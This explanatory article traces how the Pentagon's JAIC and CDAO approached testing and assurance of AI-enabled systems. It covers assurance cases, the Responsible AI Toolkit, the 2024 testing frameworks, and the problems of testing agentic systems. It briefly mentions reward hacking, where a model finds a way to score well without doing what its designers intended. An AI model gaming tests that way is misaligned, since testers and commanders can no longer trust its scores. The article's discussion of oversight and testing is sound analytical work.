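# How the Pentagon's AI offices approached AI testing and assurance

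## The Joint AI Center, Jane Pinelis and the idea of AI assurance

The US Department of Defense set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to bring AI into military use, and in 2022 folded it into a larger organization, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Both offices worked on AI-enabled systems, which are weapons, tools or services in which an AI model does part of the work. Both also had to give people in the department good reason to rely on these systems. The statistician Jane Pinelis took charge of that task in January 2020. Under her, the offices came to call it AI assurance, the process of producing arguments and evidence that justify confidence in an AI-enabled system.

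### Developmental and operational testing

The department tested its equipment long before it bought AI, and most of the vocabulary comes from that practice. Test and evaluation means measuring how a system performs and judging from the results whether it is fit for its purpose. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find and fix faults. The program office buying the system runs these tests, usually with the contractor. In operational testing, typical users try the system under realistic conditions to learn whether it works in its mission. The military services have separate organizations for this, such as the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees operational testing of major weapons independently of the programs that build them.

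This arrangement suits a system with a settled design, whose behavior engineers can largely predict from one condition to the next. It works badly for a learned model, whose behavior comes from training data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Suppose the accuracy of a model for aerial images depends on ten factors, such as light, weather, altitude and terrain, each with five settings. That makes nearly ten million combinations. Testers of ordinary equipment also face large numbers of combinations, so they try a small, well-spread sample and infer the rest. This works if performance changes gradually between the points they tried, but a learned model's performance may not. Small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output, as Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, and there is typically no formal theory to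 guarantee how the model will behave between the tested points.

Pinelis (2021) made the same complaint more bluntly in *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, saying that testers can cover only a fraction of the conditions in which an AI will operate and that generalizing from the results is "difficult to impossible". The department has since accepted this point in its own guidance. In a briefing on the department's guidebook for developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, told testers that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and that evaluation will have to extend beyond the conditions they tested.

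Training data poses a further difficulty, which Pinelis raised at a June 2021 workshop, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* from NIST, the US standards agency. A model's performance depends on how representative its data is. If developers train a model on desert footage and testers use footage from the same desert, the model can pass every test and still fail over snow. Developers also retrain models often, and a test result applies only to the version tested. Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, said in April 2025 that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

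### From the JAIC to the CDAO

The JAIC began under the department's chief information officer, with orders to coordinate every AI project worth more than $15 million a year. Its first missions were mostly non-combat. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) lists predictive maintenance, disaster relief, troop health and business processes among them. The Department of Defense reported that, by September 2020, one JAIC product was helping US Special Operations Command predict engine failures.

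In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the CDAO as the JAIC's successor, reporting directly to the deputy secretary. The new office had a wider remit, which covered strategy and policy for data and analytics as well as AI, and the shared digital infrastructure that the rest of the department would build on. It reached full operating capability in June 2022 and reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when a later deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed it under the under secretary of defense for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Feinberg said he aimed to deliver AI faster by joining research, engineering and deployment. Shanahan took the opposite view, that moving an office down the hierarchy signals to the force that its work is not a priority. If Shanahan is right, the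 move also makes the testers' work harder, since much of it consisted of persuading other parts of the department to adopt their methods.

The JAIC's testers also inherited a set of promises. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI:

- Responsible: people exercise judgment and care over AI, and remain answerable for how they develop and use it.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
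- Traceable: the staff concerned understand the technology and can audit its data sources, methods and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behavior and can disengage or switch off a system that shows it.

Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to applying these principles throughout a system's life. The department later added a strategy, called the Pathway, and a set of tools, called the Toolkit. Of the five principles, only "reliable" is clearly something to assess on a test range, and none has a unit of measurement.

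### The JAIC's test team

Pinelis came from operational testing. According to AIAA's *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, a biography from an aerospace engineers' society, she led the design and analysis of a Marine Corps study on integrating women into combat roles, then managed a team of scientists who supported the operational test office. From there she went to Project Maven, the department's early effort to have computer vision pick out objects in drone video, as its first director of test and evaluation. (Maven's name survives in Palantir's Maven Smart System, through which US Central Command used the AI model Claude in the 2026 war with Iran, as Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe.)

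At Maven, several vendors offered models for the same work, and Pinelis's team had to recommend which were fit to field. The team devised measures for each level of testing and based its recommendations on the results. It tested models for machine translation, facial recognition and language processing as well as images, and Pinelis also oversaw tests of the models with their users. *Responsible Speed* (2022), Scale AI's summary of an interview with her, traces the CDAO's assurance branch to this framework for judging vendors' models. Scale AI sells AI services to the government, but the account is plausible because the JAIC's first testing tools were also used to judge vendors' models.

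The main tool was a test harness, software that runs a model on stored test data and scores the output. The JAIC reported in May 2020 that it had bought one for its logistics work and planned to eventually open it to testers across the department. Pinelis described the process that summer in Route Fifty's *JAIC to expand ethics team* (2020). A vendor submits a model, gets the scores, improves the model and resubmits it until it is good enough to move on to integration and operational testing. Every vendor's model is scored the same way, and tests are easy to repeat after an update, but the harness measures only the model's output on the stored data.

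So the harness covered only the first of what Pinelis, at the NIST workshop, called the four pillars of testing. In the first, testers run the algorithm on data they have held back from training. In the second, system integration, they check whether the model still works and resists attack once engineers have connected it to other equipment. The third is human-systems integration, where the JAIC's testers looked for users who trust the system too much and misuse it, or trust it too little and leave it switched off, and for the overload or inattention that automation can cause. The fourth is operational testing. To prepare for the main operational trial, Pinelis proposed smaller, more frequent tests that build up to it, each stressing one aspect of the mission. Since nobody can test for everything, she also wanted failures to be "graceful", as when a drone that loses track of its position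 turns for home instead of flying on.

No single office could do all this for the whole department. In February 2021, Pinelis announced plans for a contract with several companies that any defense office working on AI could use to buy testing (Edwards, 2021). By that October, her list of what it would cover included test planning, data sets, operational tests, adversarial attacks and "emergent behavior", meaning things a system does that nobody designed into it. The team also wrote guidance to help testers with no AI background draft a reasonable first test plan. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) was still written for such testers and was meant to get them to an 80 to 90 percent solution. The office's four testing frameworks from that year continued the effort.

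The ethical principles were harder to build into the routine. At a government conference in August 2020, Route Fifty reported, Pinelis called ethical requirements "very qualitative" and said that her team had to turn them into something objective and quantifiable for each product. "Equitable" might become a limit on the gap between a face recognizer's error rates for different groups. "Governable" might become the number of seconds an operator needs to shut a system down. But a small gap in error rates is little evidence that a particular use of face recognition is fair, and a fast shutdown does not help an operator who has not noticed the problem. Two years later the office had given up on a purely numerical answer. CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022) warned programs that there would be no "magic" Responsible AI numbers to set requirements against, so they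 would have to combine several kinds of evidence into an argument.

### Arguments, evidence and justified confidence

In January 2022 the JAIC made Pinelis its first chief of AI assurance, a position overseeing both the head of testing and the head of Responsible AI. She held the job part-time, alongside a post at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. In DefenseScoop's *JAIC creates new position for ‘AI assurance’*, a spokeswoman said the JAIC had joined testing and Responsible AI to put the principles into practice through a robust assurance process. Pinelis said assurance could go beyond formal test methods and draw on mathematical reasoning and qualitative argument as well as test scores.

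Jon Elliott, in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), summarized this as "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". Elliott was the CDAO's testing chief under Pinelis, and much of the presentation repeats hers of the year before. Evidence needs an argument because a test score applies to the test, and somebody has to explain why it should hold in the field. The confidence also had to be justified because Pinelis's team considered both too much and too little trust in a system to be faults, so persuading soldiers to like a tool would not have met the goal. In GovCIO Media's *DOD CDAO Defines AI Goals For Warfighter Support* (2022), Pinelis conceded that no system will ever be perfect and set the standard as equipment that is "an asset and not a liability".

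DefenseScoop quotes Pinelis as saying that a warfighter needs different evidence to be confident in a system than an acquisition official or an international ally does. Elliott's list of stakeholders adds commanders, program managers, regulators and taxpayers. Neither specified what evidence each group should get, but it is easy to infer. A commander decides where and when to use the system, and so needs to know the conditions in which it fails. A program manager needs to know whether it meets the requirements in the contract, and whether the next version will. The public cannot read classified test reports, so it needs to know that someone independent has read them and who is responsible for mistakes.

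Pinelis had a strategic argument for testing. She wrote in 2021 that the department does not need to be fastest, but should develop AI "fast enough and better". On her slide, she called testing an opportunity for asymmetric advantage, and Elliott made the same claim about assurance in a version of the slide a year later. Neither presentation compares forces that tested more with forces that tested less, so the claim is best read as a bet. The reasoning behind it is sound but limited. Pinelis argued at the NIST workshop that when nobody understands how a system behaves, the lack of performance guarantees can outweigh its benefits. She also said that testing should not take so long that "the system becomes irrelevant to the warfighter", according to MeriTalk (2020). What counts as fast enough depends on what an adversary fields, which testers do not control.

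An assurance case is the document that puts the formula into practice. It contains a claim about a system, the evidence for the claim, and the argument that connects the two. Here is an invented example for a model that marks trucks in drone video.

- Claim: over desert, in daylight and clear weather, the model marks at least 90 percent of the trucks in view.
- Evidence: on footage held back from training, it marked 940 of 1,000 trucks.
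- Argument: the footage came from the same cameras, heights and terrain that the unit will use, and a result of 94 percent on a sample of that size leaves a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the true rate is very probably above 90 percent.

The argument depends mostly on the last item. If all 1,000 trucks appeared in only 20 flights, they are not 1,000 independent trials, and the margin of error is wider. If the enemy starts covering its trucks with netting, the claim fails even though the test score was accurate. A reader who sees only the 94 percent figure will miss both problems. The claim also leaves out how often the model marks a truck that is not there, which might matter more to a commander. A full case would break a broad claim into many claims of this size and argue for each.

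### The 2025 framework

Elliott also co-wrote the most developed version of the idea, the 2025 framework by Kapusta and colleagues from the CDAO, the Johns Hopkins laboratory and the research organization MITRE. In their framework, the top claim of every case is that the system will achieve its purpose, within its defined scope and throughout its life, "without introducing unacceptable risks". Everything else in the case supports that claim.

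The work has three phases. In the first, preparation, developers describe the mission and the system, including ways people might foreseeably misuse it, then split the top claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each needs and who will review it. In the second, they establish assurance by assessing the system, fixing the problems they find and checking the fixes, and they repeat this until the stakeholders accept the case. The third phase lasts as long as the system is in service. Operators watch for drift (a gradual mismatch between the model and the conditions around it), control which version is in use, investigate accidents, and reassess the system at intervals and after any major change. A bad finding can send the system back to an earlier phase.

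That last phase is the clearest advance on 2022, when Elliott listed testing after deployment as a new addition and was still asking how to instrument fielded systems for monitoring and when to intervene. Under the 2025 framework, assurance lapses unless somebody maintains it. The framework also addresses a problem with dividing the work between security and safety teams. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes a security test limited to ordinary software flaws, and then passes a safety review of its mechanical parts. Neither team has checked whether a doctored image could trick the robot's vision model into a dangerous maneuver. A single assurance case for the whole system makes that gap visible to a reviewer.

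Kapusta and colleagues describe the framework's steps only at a high level and leave templates and worked examples to future work. They expect the framework to speed up fielding, mainly because developers would know in advance what approval requires and would not have to repeat tests for separate offices. This is reasonable, but they report no trial of the framework on a real program.

### How much evidence is enough

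In a 2023 study for the Air Force, the National Academies called this the fundamental question, and the assurance case does not answer it. Statistics can help answer part of it. Suppose a commander will accept a dangerous failure in no more than one use in a thousand. If the uses are independent, about 3,000 in a row without such a failure would support, at 95 percent confidence, the claim that the system meets that limit. But the commander chose the limit, and no calculation shows that the trials resembled the war in which the system will be used. If the developer then retrains the model, somebody has to judge how many of the trials to repeat.

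Kapusta and colleagues leave such judgments open on purpose. Their framework doesn't set an acceptable level of performance or risk, or prescribe how to assess a system or who should do it. This is sensible because a threshold that suits a parts-ordering tool would be reckless for a weapon. The drawback is that developers, who want their system fielded, set the criteria by which everyone else will express confidence in it. People writing a case to win approval are also tempted to gather only the favorable evidence. Stakeholders can check both problems by refusing to accept a case, but this requires people with the time and knowledge to read it critically, and they are scarce. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the Pentagon office responsible for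 overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

Pinelis now works outside the department. As of March 2026, CSIS, a Washington think tank, listed her as chief AI engineer of the Applied Information Sciences Branch at the Johns Hopkins laboratory. In 2020, MeriTalk reported, she told a government conference that her team took part in discussions of AI policy but did not dictate it. She is firmer about who should decide in AFCEA's *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*, an account of a more recent conference panel, where she says that the government should enforce a set of testing policies for AI systems. She wants tests early enough for developers to fix mistakes before they build on them, and often enough to keep up with changes. She also wants simulations and data storage to make the tests repeatable. On the same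 panel, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, warned against putting generative AI into weapons after the government had reorganized and reduced the organization that would test it.

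## The 2022 Responsible AI Pathway and the Toolkit

While Pinelis's team worked on how to test AI, the department's leaders were deciding who else had to act on the ethical principles. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Hicks reaffirmed the principles in a memo and set six priorities, called tenets, for putting them into practice. In June 2022 she signed the plan that followed, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), which divides the work into 64 tasks, or lines of effort. A key product of the plan is the Responsible AI Toolkit (the Toolkit), a website with questions, templates and links to software to help project teams apply the principles to their own systems. CDAO (2022) called the principles "a necessary north star" but told programs that they were not enough on their own.

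### The tenets and the lines of effort

The six tenets cover much more than testing:

- Governance: the department and its parts set up oversight of AI and make clear who answers for it.
- Warfighter trust: operators get training, and testers get a framework that includes live monitoring, measures of a model's confidence and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: teams manage the risks of AI from the first design through purchase and use.
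- Requirements validation: the officials who approve what a new system must do make Responsible AI part of those requirements.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: the department works with allies, companies and universities on shared practices.
- Workforce: the department recruits, trains and keeps people who understand Responsible AI.

*Artificial Intelligence*, published by the GAO, Congress's auditor, on October 14, 2026, describes how the work is divided. The CDAO writes guidance and policy for everyone. The components (the military services, defense agencies and similar bodies) carry out the lines of effort that fall to them and have to find the staff and expertise themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was choosing a Responsible AI lead for each component. This division keeps the work close to the systems, but the CDAO has to coordinate people whose bosses and budgets are in other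 organizations.

Three of the tasks bear directly on testing. One was a framework to set out how testing fits into every stage of a system's life, including the time after release. The CDAO published its testing frameworks in 2024. Another was a shared collection of test methods and software, drawing on industry and academic work, so that each program would not have to build its own. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, give the test harness and software that looks for bias in data as examples of such tools. (Matthew Johnson was the CDAO's acting chief of Responsible AI, and Michael Hanna a naval intelligence officer.)

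The third task was to develop standard contract language that would let the government test a vendor's model independently and require the vendor to fix faults. Without such terms, a program that has bought only the right to use a model may have no way to examine it. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*, which describes the first version of the Toolkit, still lists the contract language among the office's plans for the near future.

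### How the Toolkit works

The CDAO opened the Toolkit to the public in November 2023. In CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), the announcement, the office said it hoped to make the department's approach more transparent. Its designers borrowed from NIST's risk framework, from an engineering standard for ethical concerns and from worksheets by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. The core of the Toolkit is a long questionnaire, the SHIELD assessment, whose name stands for six activities. For a model that marks trucks in drone video, they might go like this:

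1. Set foundations. The team lists the laws, policies and principles that apply, and the harms and opportunities it can foresee. One harm is that the model marks a bus as a military truck.
2. Hone operationalizations. The team turns each concern into something it can assess, such as the share of buses that the model marks as trucks.
3. Improve and innovate. The team tries to reduce the risk, perhaps by adding footage of buses to the training data.
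4. Evaluate progress. The team measures whether the change worked.
5. Log for traceability. The team checks that its documents are in order and shares what it has learned.
6. Detect via continuous monitoring. Once the model is in service, the team watches for worse performance, for instance when winter comes.

The order is looser in practice. A project goes through seven phases from first idea to daily use, and some activities happen in more than one. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* has teams refine their measures in both the second and third phases.

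A list of "statements of concern" connects the activities. Each statement describes a risk or an opportunity in a sentence or two and estimates its likelihood and impact. The team prioritizes the statements, proposes remedies and decides how to tell whether the remedies work. One of the CDAO's *Examples of Statements of Concern* is that a project might accidentally disclose sensitive data about people. The CDAO suggests measuring this with software that monitors the risk of re-identification. The remedies it lists include anonymizing the data, encrypting it and limiting what users can store on personal devices.

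Teams can filter the questions by role, so a data engineer and a commander see different ones. A chart shows who does each task, who approves it and who only needs to hear about it. Some questions are labeled "gate", meaning the team should settle them before moving to the next phase. In its guide to the website, *Responsible AI Toolkit*, CDAO lets projects set the thresholds for their own gates because they know their field best. That is reasonable for a tool that has to serve both payroll software and drones, but it also means a team can decide what counts as passing and whether it has passed.

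The Toolkit depends on tests done elsewhere. The CDAO questions for deployment include only one on operational testing: whether the team has tried the system in an operational context and on operational hardware. A "yes" shows that a test took place, but not how many trials it included or how closely they resembled combat.

Teams can use the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) to find risks under six headings, which are social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. A team of engineers might otherwise consider only technological and operational risks and overlook, say, an ally's objection to drones filming its roads. DAGR treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence, so a rare error that could kill people can outrank a frequent one that wastes an analyst's time. Johnson and Hanna add that when systems are linked, risk also depends on how much one relies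 on another. One truck missed by the truck model can endanger a convoy if the route-planning software has no other source on enemy positions, but may not matter if it has three others. DAGR also suggests an order of priority for dealing with risks, starting with data and ending with the operation of the model.

These are useful prompts, but a team has to estimate the likelihoods itself. This is hard for a learned model in unfamiliar conditions, for the same reasons that the model is hard to test, and a risk score that multiplies likelihood by consequence is no more reliable than the likelihood estimate.

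Once a team has identified its risks, the assessment directs it to a list of about 70 tools. Suppose the team wants the truck model to be governable, which includes being able to detect unintended consequences. CDAO's guide recommends software for out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, such as the model's first images of snow, so that an operator knows to distrust the output. Most of the tools are open-source. CDAO's *RAI Tools List* offers them as illustrations, endorses none, and reminds staff to go through the normal approval process before using one. CDAO planned to replace many of them with the department's own tools.

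CDAO's *Resources*, a list of the office's publications, dates version 1.0 of a Toolkit for generative AI to December 2024. Johnson and Hanna had said in February that such a version was coming. There is a good case for treating generative AI separately, because the "reliable" principle commits the Pentagon to testing a system within its well-defined uses. A model that marks trucks has one such use, but a chatbot's users may have it summarize a report and then plan a supply route. Often there is also no single right answer to score a chatbot against, so a team has to decide what counts as an error before it can measure an error rate.

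### Traceability, from principle to record

Traceability is one of the easier principles to follow through the Toolkit. It calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". In the assessment phase, the CDAO turns part of this into two questions: "What ensures data provenance? How are transformations and cleaning recorded?" Provenance means where the data came from and who has handled it since. The team records its answers on a data card, a short document describing a data set, using a template from the Toolkit.

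A hypothetical card for the truck model might list 12,000 images from 60 flights over two deserts, and note that an engineer deleted 900 blurred images and two analysts labeled the rest. When the system is ready to deploy, the team updates the card, arranges audits of the sensors, data and model, and sets up a log of failures and a procedure for finding their causes. If the model then starts missing trucks in fog, an investigator can see from the card that someone deleted the blurred images and suspect that the foggy ones were among them. Without the card, the investigator would have to find the engineer and rely on their memory.

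All of this works only if the team knows the facts, which vendors often keep secret. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of a GAO report, an Air Force respondent told the GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data and algorithms. A team using such a model can fill in the card for its own data but not for the data used to train the model. The contract language that the Pathway called for would help more than adding another question would.

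### A voluntary process

The CDAO's guide describes the Toolkit as voluntary and without "any legal or policy authority" of its own. The office's later front page, which renames it the "Reliable" AI Toolkit, calls it a CDAO "self-assessment tool". No rule in the Toolkit prohibits a program manager from ignoring it, answering half the questions or going through a gate with a problem unsolved.

The Toolkit's existence is therefore no evidence about any particular system. CDAO states on its web page *Responsible AI* that the department does not develop or deploy AI unless it is aligned with the ethical principles. A voluntary questionnaire cannot support so broad a claim. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) also reported some evidence against it. Four of the ten respondents in a GAO survey said that no requirements for their AI project matched the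 Responsible AI tenets.

Autonomous weapons are a partial exception. Under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, projects must show that they have plans to keep the weapon consistent with the principles and the Pathway, and they can use the Toolkit's records to show this. Johnson and Hanna wanted to treat this as a trial run for similar requirements in other policies, which suggests that they did not expect voluntary compliance to be enough everywhere.

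The CDAO's main argument for Responsible AI is that it speeds adoption. Soldiers hesitate to use equipment they do not trust, and addressing its risks gives them better reason to trust it. Johnson (2025) shortened this to "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First" in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*. Johnson and Hanna extended the argument to companies, the public and allies, and by early 2024 the CDAO had made a version of the Toolkit for NATO. If the argument is right, programs have a reason to use the Toolkit without being ordered to. Johnson and Hanna point out that existing assessments can already overwhelm a small team, so requiring the Toolkit might even backfire. The paperwork can also help managers get a project through legal and security reviews, and it gives them something to show critics.

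Relying on this is a problem because the work and the benefits fall to different people. A program manager spends the time now, against a deadline, while the operators who benefit may not see the system for years and have little reason to read the questionnaire. An impressive demonstration can also build trust with less effort. To find out whether Responsible AI speeds adoption, the department could compare projects that used the Toolkit with similar ones that did not. Johnson and Hanna listed tracking its influence on mission success among their priorities, but neither their slides nor Johnson's from 2025 contain any results.

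Because the Toolkit is a voluntary checklist, it binds nobody and cannot be treated as a safeguard. It could well still help a conscientious team build a better system, and Johnson's slides present it as a way to document an assurance case, which Pinelis had wanted programs to produce.

### How much of the plan the department carried out

In April 2026, almost four years after Hicks signed the Pathway, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were incomplete. Bot Mutiny reported that the GAO took this figure from the CDAO's own documentation. The figure is a crude measure of progress, since appointing a lead official counts as much as building a test framework.

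Oliverio reported that the office had filled only three of its ten Responsible AI posts by February 2026. A 2023 memo had authorized the ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist. CDAO officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other seven while the office restructured after its move in August 2025.

Before that move, in spring 2025, DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff from the wider office. Those who had left included Bonnie Evangelista, the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, and the leaders of mission analytics and of the office's command-and-control work. One official said the organization was "clearly in crisis", with people leaving by choice or through the Trump administration's workforce cuts. A defense official replied that many of the changes were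 meant to match staff to the office's functions, and that the CDAO was continuing its mission. At the time, nobody had publicly named a successor to Evangelista.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components were supposed to coordinate this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told the GAO that they were busy with other priorities, including the generative AI toolkit. But version 1.0 of the toolkit came out in December 2024, so finishing it can explain only the start of the gap. According to Bot Mutiny, officials from four components told the GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway. The Air Force was building its own oversight system and struggled to learn what other components were doing. The council has started meeting again, but it still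 has no charter setting out its members' duties or how often it meets, and the GAO warned that the meetings could lapse again.

In November 2024, the DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, a review of how the CDAO governs and buys AI, found that the office's role was already unclear and that the directive and instruction governing it were still drafts. The GAO's 2026 report cites a chartering directive for the office, so the department has since filled at least part of that gap.

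The GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address its shortage of Responsible AI staff. The department agreed to both in an email, although CDAO officials had already said that they did not expect to hire. The department's response to an earlier recommendation suggests that it may not follow through. The GAO had asked the CDAO to set a timeline for working out who belongs to the department's AI workforce. The department partly agreed, and in August 2024 it promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, adding that it would need more money to finish. A year later it had given the GAO no further update. The GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration were still open in May 2026, and the GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out.

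## The 2024 frameworks for testing AI

The Toolkit left the testing to others. The CDAO gave those testers more help in four documents dated April 2024, each covering one stage: the AI model by itself, the model inside a larger system, people using the system, and the system on a realistic mission. The stages correspond to the four pillars Pinelis described in 2021.

The frameworks are for writing a test strategy, the early plan for what a program will measure, when, and with what data. CDAO slides from that February describe the intended readers as novices in AI, defense testing, or both. In its announcement, CDAO (2024) called the frameworks a "first step" and promised more technical guidebooks.

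The frameworks are advisory, so a program manager can ignore them without breaking any rule. The CDAO knew that this left testers in a weak position, and its slides include a plan to turn good practice into policy so that testers would have more leverage when negotiating with programs. Other parts of the department provided some of that leverage. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) assigns responsibilities for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a section on the frameworks.

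### The model and its score

The first framework covers the model's data and algorithms. A strategy for this stage has to address data integrity, bias reduction, model resilience and drift monitoring, so testers need to decide which data to withhold from developers, which conditions to score separately, how to stress the model, and how to detect any drop in its performance after release.

A model's score can be misleading if the model has fitted its training data too closely, or if it has found a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, which engineers call reward hacking. Based on its experience helping programs with their tests, the CDAO team warned testers that they would "almost certainly" split their data between training and testing wrongly the first time, and should save some for later. It added that the measures a program starts with will not be the right ones for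 the system.

A sound test of a model can still mislead. In an invented example, testers show a detector 200 pictures of military vehicles and 200 of lookalikes, such as farm trucks. The detector flags 180 of the vehicles and 10 of the lookalikes, so about 95 percent of its 190 alerts are right.

A unit then uses the detector over an area with 20 military vehicles and 2,000 lookalikes. At the same rates, it produces 18 true alerts and 100 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its alerts are right. The percentage is low because the area has 100 lookalikes for each vehicle, while the test set had one. With that many lookalikes, even a small error rate produces more false alerts than there are vehicles.

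The rates are also only estimates. If the pictures are independent, 180 hits out of 200 put the true detection rate between about 85 and 93 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The unit would find about 17 vehicles at the low end and 19 at the high end. The uncertainty about false alerts matters much more. Ten errors in 200 put the true rate between about 3 and 9 percent, or roughly 55 to 180 false alerts in the area. For half of the alerts to be right, the rate would have to fall to 0.9 percent. To show that it had fallen that far, testers would need to run the detector on about 330 lookalikes with no false alerts.

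### From the model to the mission

Under the systems integration framework, the strategy has to address functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security. Testers might check whether the detector still finds 90 percent of vehicles after the drone's radio link has compressed the video, and whether each alert appears at the right place on the unit's map. They would also try to tamper with the video feed. Updates are frequent, and a retrained model can break a connection that worked the month before, so the strategy needs to specify which tests to repeat after an update.

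CDAO defines the next stage as evaluating whether the system helps its users understand their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. The strategy has to cover users' trust, their mental workload and how much they can see of how the system works. If an analyst spends 30 seconds on each of the detector's 118 alerts, checking them takes about an hour. More than five out of six are false, so the analyst may start dismissing alerts without checking them. Testers could give some analysts the detector and others only the video, then compare how many vehicles each group finds and how long it takes. The work is harder if the model gives no reasons for its output, because the analyst cannot tell why it flagged a tractor.

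The last framework covers operational testing, in which the unit should face a realistic adversary. Testers judge effectiveness (whether the unit can accomplish the mission with the system), suitability (whether the unit can keep the system working in the field) and survivability (whether the system withstands attack). For the detector, the adversary should have camouflage nets and decoys, and should move its vehicles. The detector's accuracy alone wouldn't decide the result. A unit with a second sensor that checks alerts in moments might do well even if only 15 percent of them are right, while another might fail with 95 percent right because the alerts arrive after the vehicles have left.

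The CDAO's slides say that AI makes it harder to decide how much testing is enough. They also recommend using test results to choose which data to collect next. In the example, the developers should collect more pictures of farm trucks.

### JATIC, the shared software

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is the CDAO's program to provide a common set of tools for testing AI. Pentagon programs had been paying for test tools separately, and a report the CDAO cited found widespread interest in a common set. By February 2024, JATIC consisted mainly of Python libraries that share formats for models, data and measures, so testers can combine the libraries. IBM, MIT and several smaller organizations developed the tools, and some were already open-source.

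Several of these tools would be useful for the detector. One divides the pictures into training and test sets without favoring some types of vehicle. Another alters stored pictures to imitate the effects of a real sensor, so testers can see how far the score falls. A third highlights the parts of a picture that influenced the output, and might reveal that the detector is responding to roads instead of vehicles. A fourth uses the model's output to find pictures that people probably mislabeled. For offices without suitable computing systems, JATIC offered a platform called RAVEN, which runs the tests and tracks each version of a model.

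JATIC was "focused entirely" on testing models, beginning with those that classify images or detect objects. The CDAO reasoned that such tools work across many missions, while the later stages of testing require knowledge of the particular system. This was a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it meant that the common software supported only the first framework. In the detector example, the problem appears at a later stage. The CDAO named a lack of tools for testing under operationally realistic conditions as one of the main problems in testing AI.

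CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* page still listed JATIC beside the four frameworks in July 2026. The listing is weak evidence that programs use the software or that it has kept up with newer kinds of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reported in March that the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were looking for a system that could keep testing new models "against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released". The request also covered how well people and AI work together. It suggests that the department did not think its existing tools could do all this, though it does not show that JATIC had failed at its narrower job.

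### Systems that choose their own steps

An AI agent is harder to test than a detector. It receives a goal, then chooses its own steps, uses software tools, remembers earlier work and may hand tasks to other agents. In June 2026 the department announced Agent Network, in which agents will scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously.

Established test methods cannot yet support broad claims about how such systems will behave in the field, argue Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They took 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice presupposes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them:

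- Specifiability: testers can describe in advance how the system may behave, what inputs it will receive, and which tools and platforms it will connect to.
- Stability: repeated trials sample the same process, a test result stays valid until someone declares a change, and the system's objective stays fixed.
- Composability: a component's behavior when tested alone is a reliable guide to its behavior in the assembled system.
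- Supervisability: a human operator understands the system, and has enough authority and time to stop it.

One of the study's five scenarios involves an agent that maintains a shared picture of the surrounding sea for a group of warships and decides which radars, aircraft and allied networks to query. If testers switch off a radar to see how the agent copes, it turns to other sources. Its inputs then change along with the test condition, so the testers cannot easily tell which change produced the result.

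The agent also keeps its picture from one watch to the next, and it stores its own inferences among the observations without marking them. It might infer on Monday that a distant contact is a fishing boat. By Wednesday the officer on watch cannot distinguish that guess from a sighting, and the agent may be searching elsewhere because of it. The agent no longer behaves like the one the testers examined, but nothing prompts a new test because nobody has changed the software. Wiping its memory would restore the tested version, but the ships need the agent to remember.

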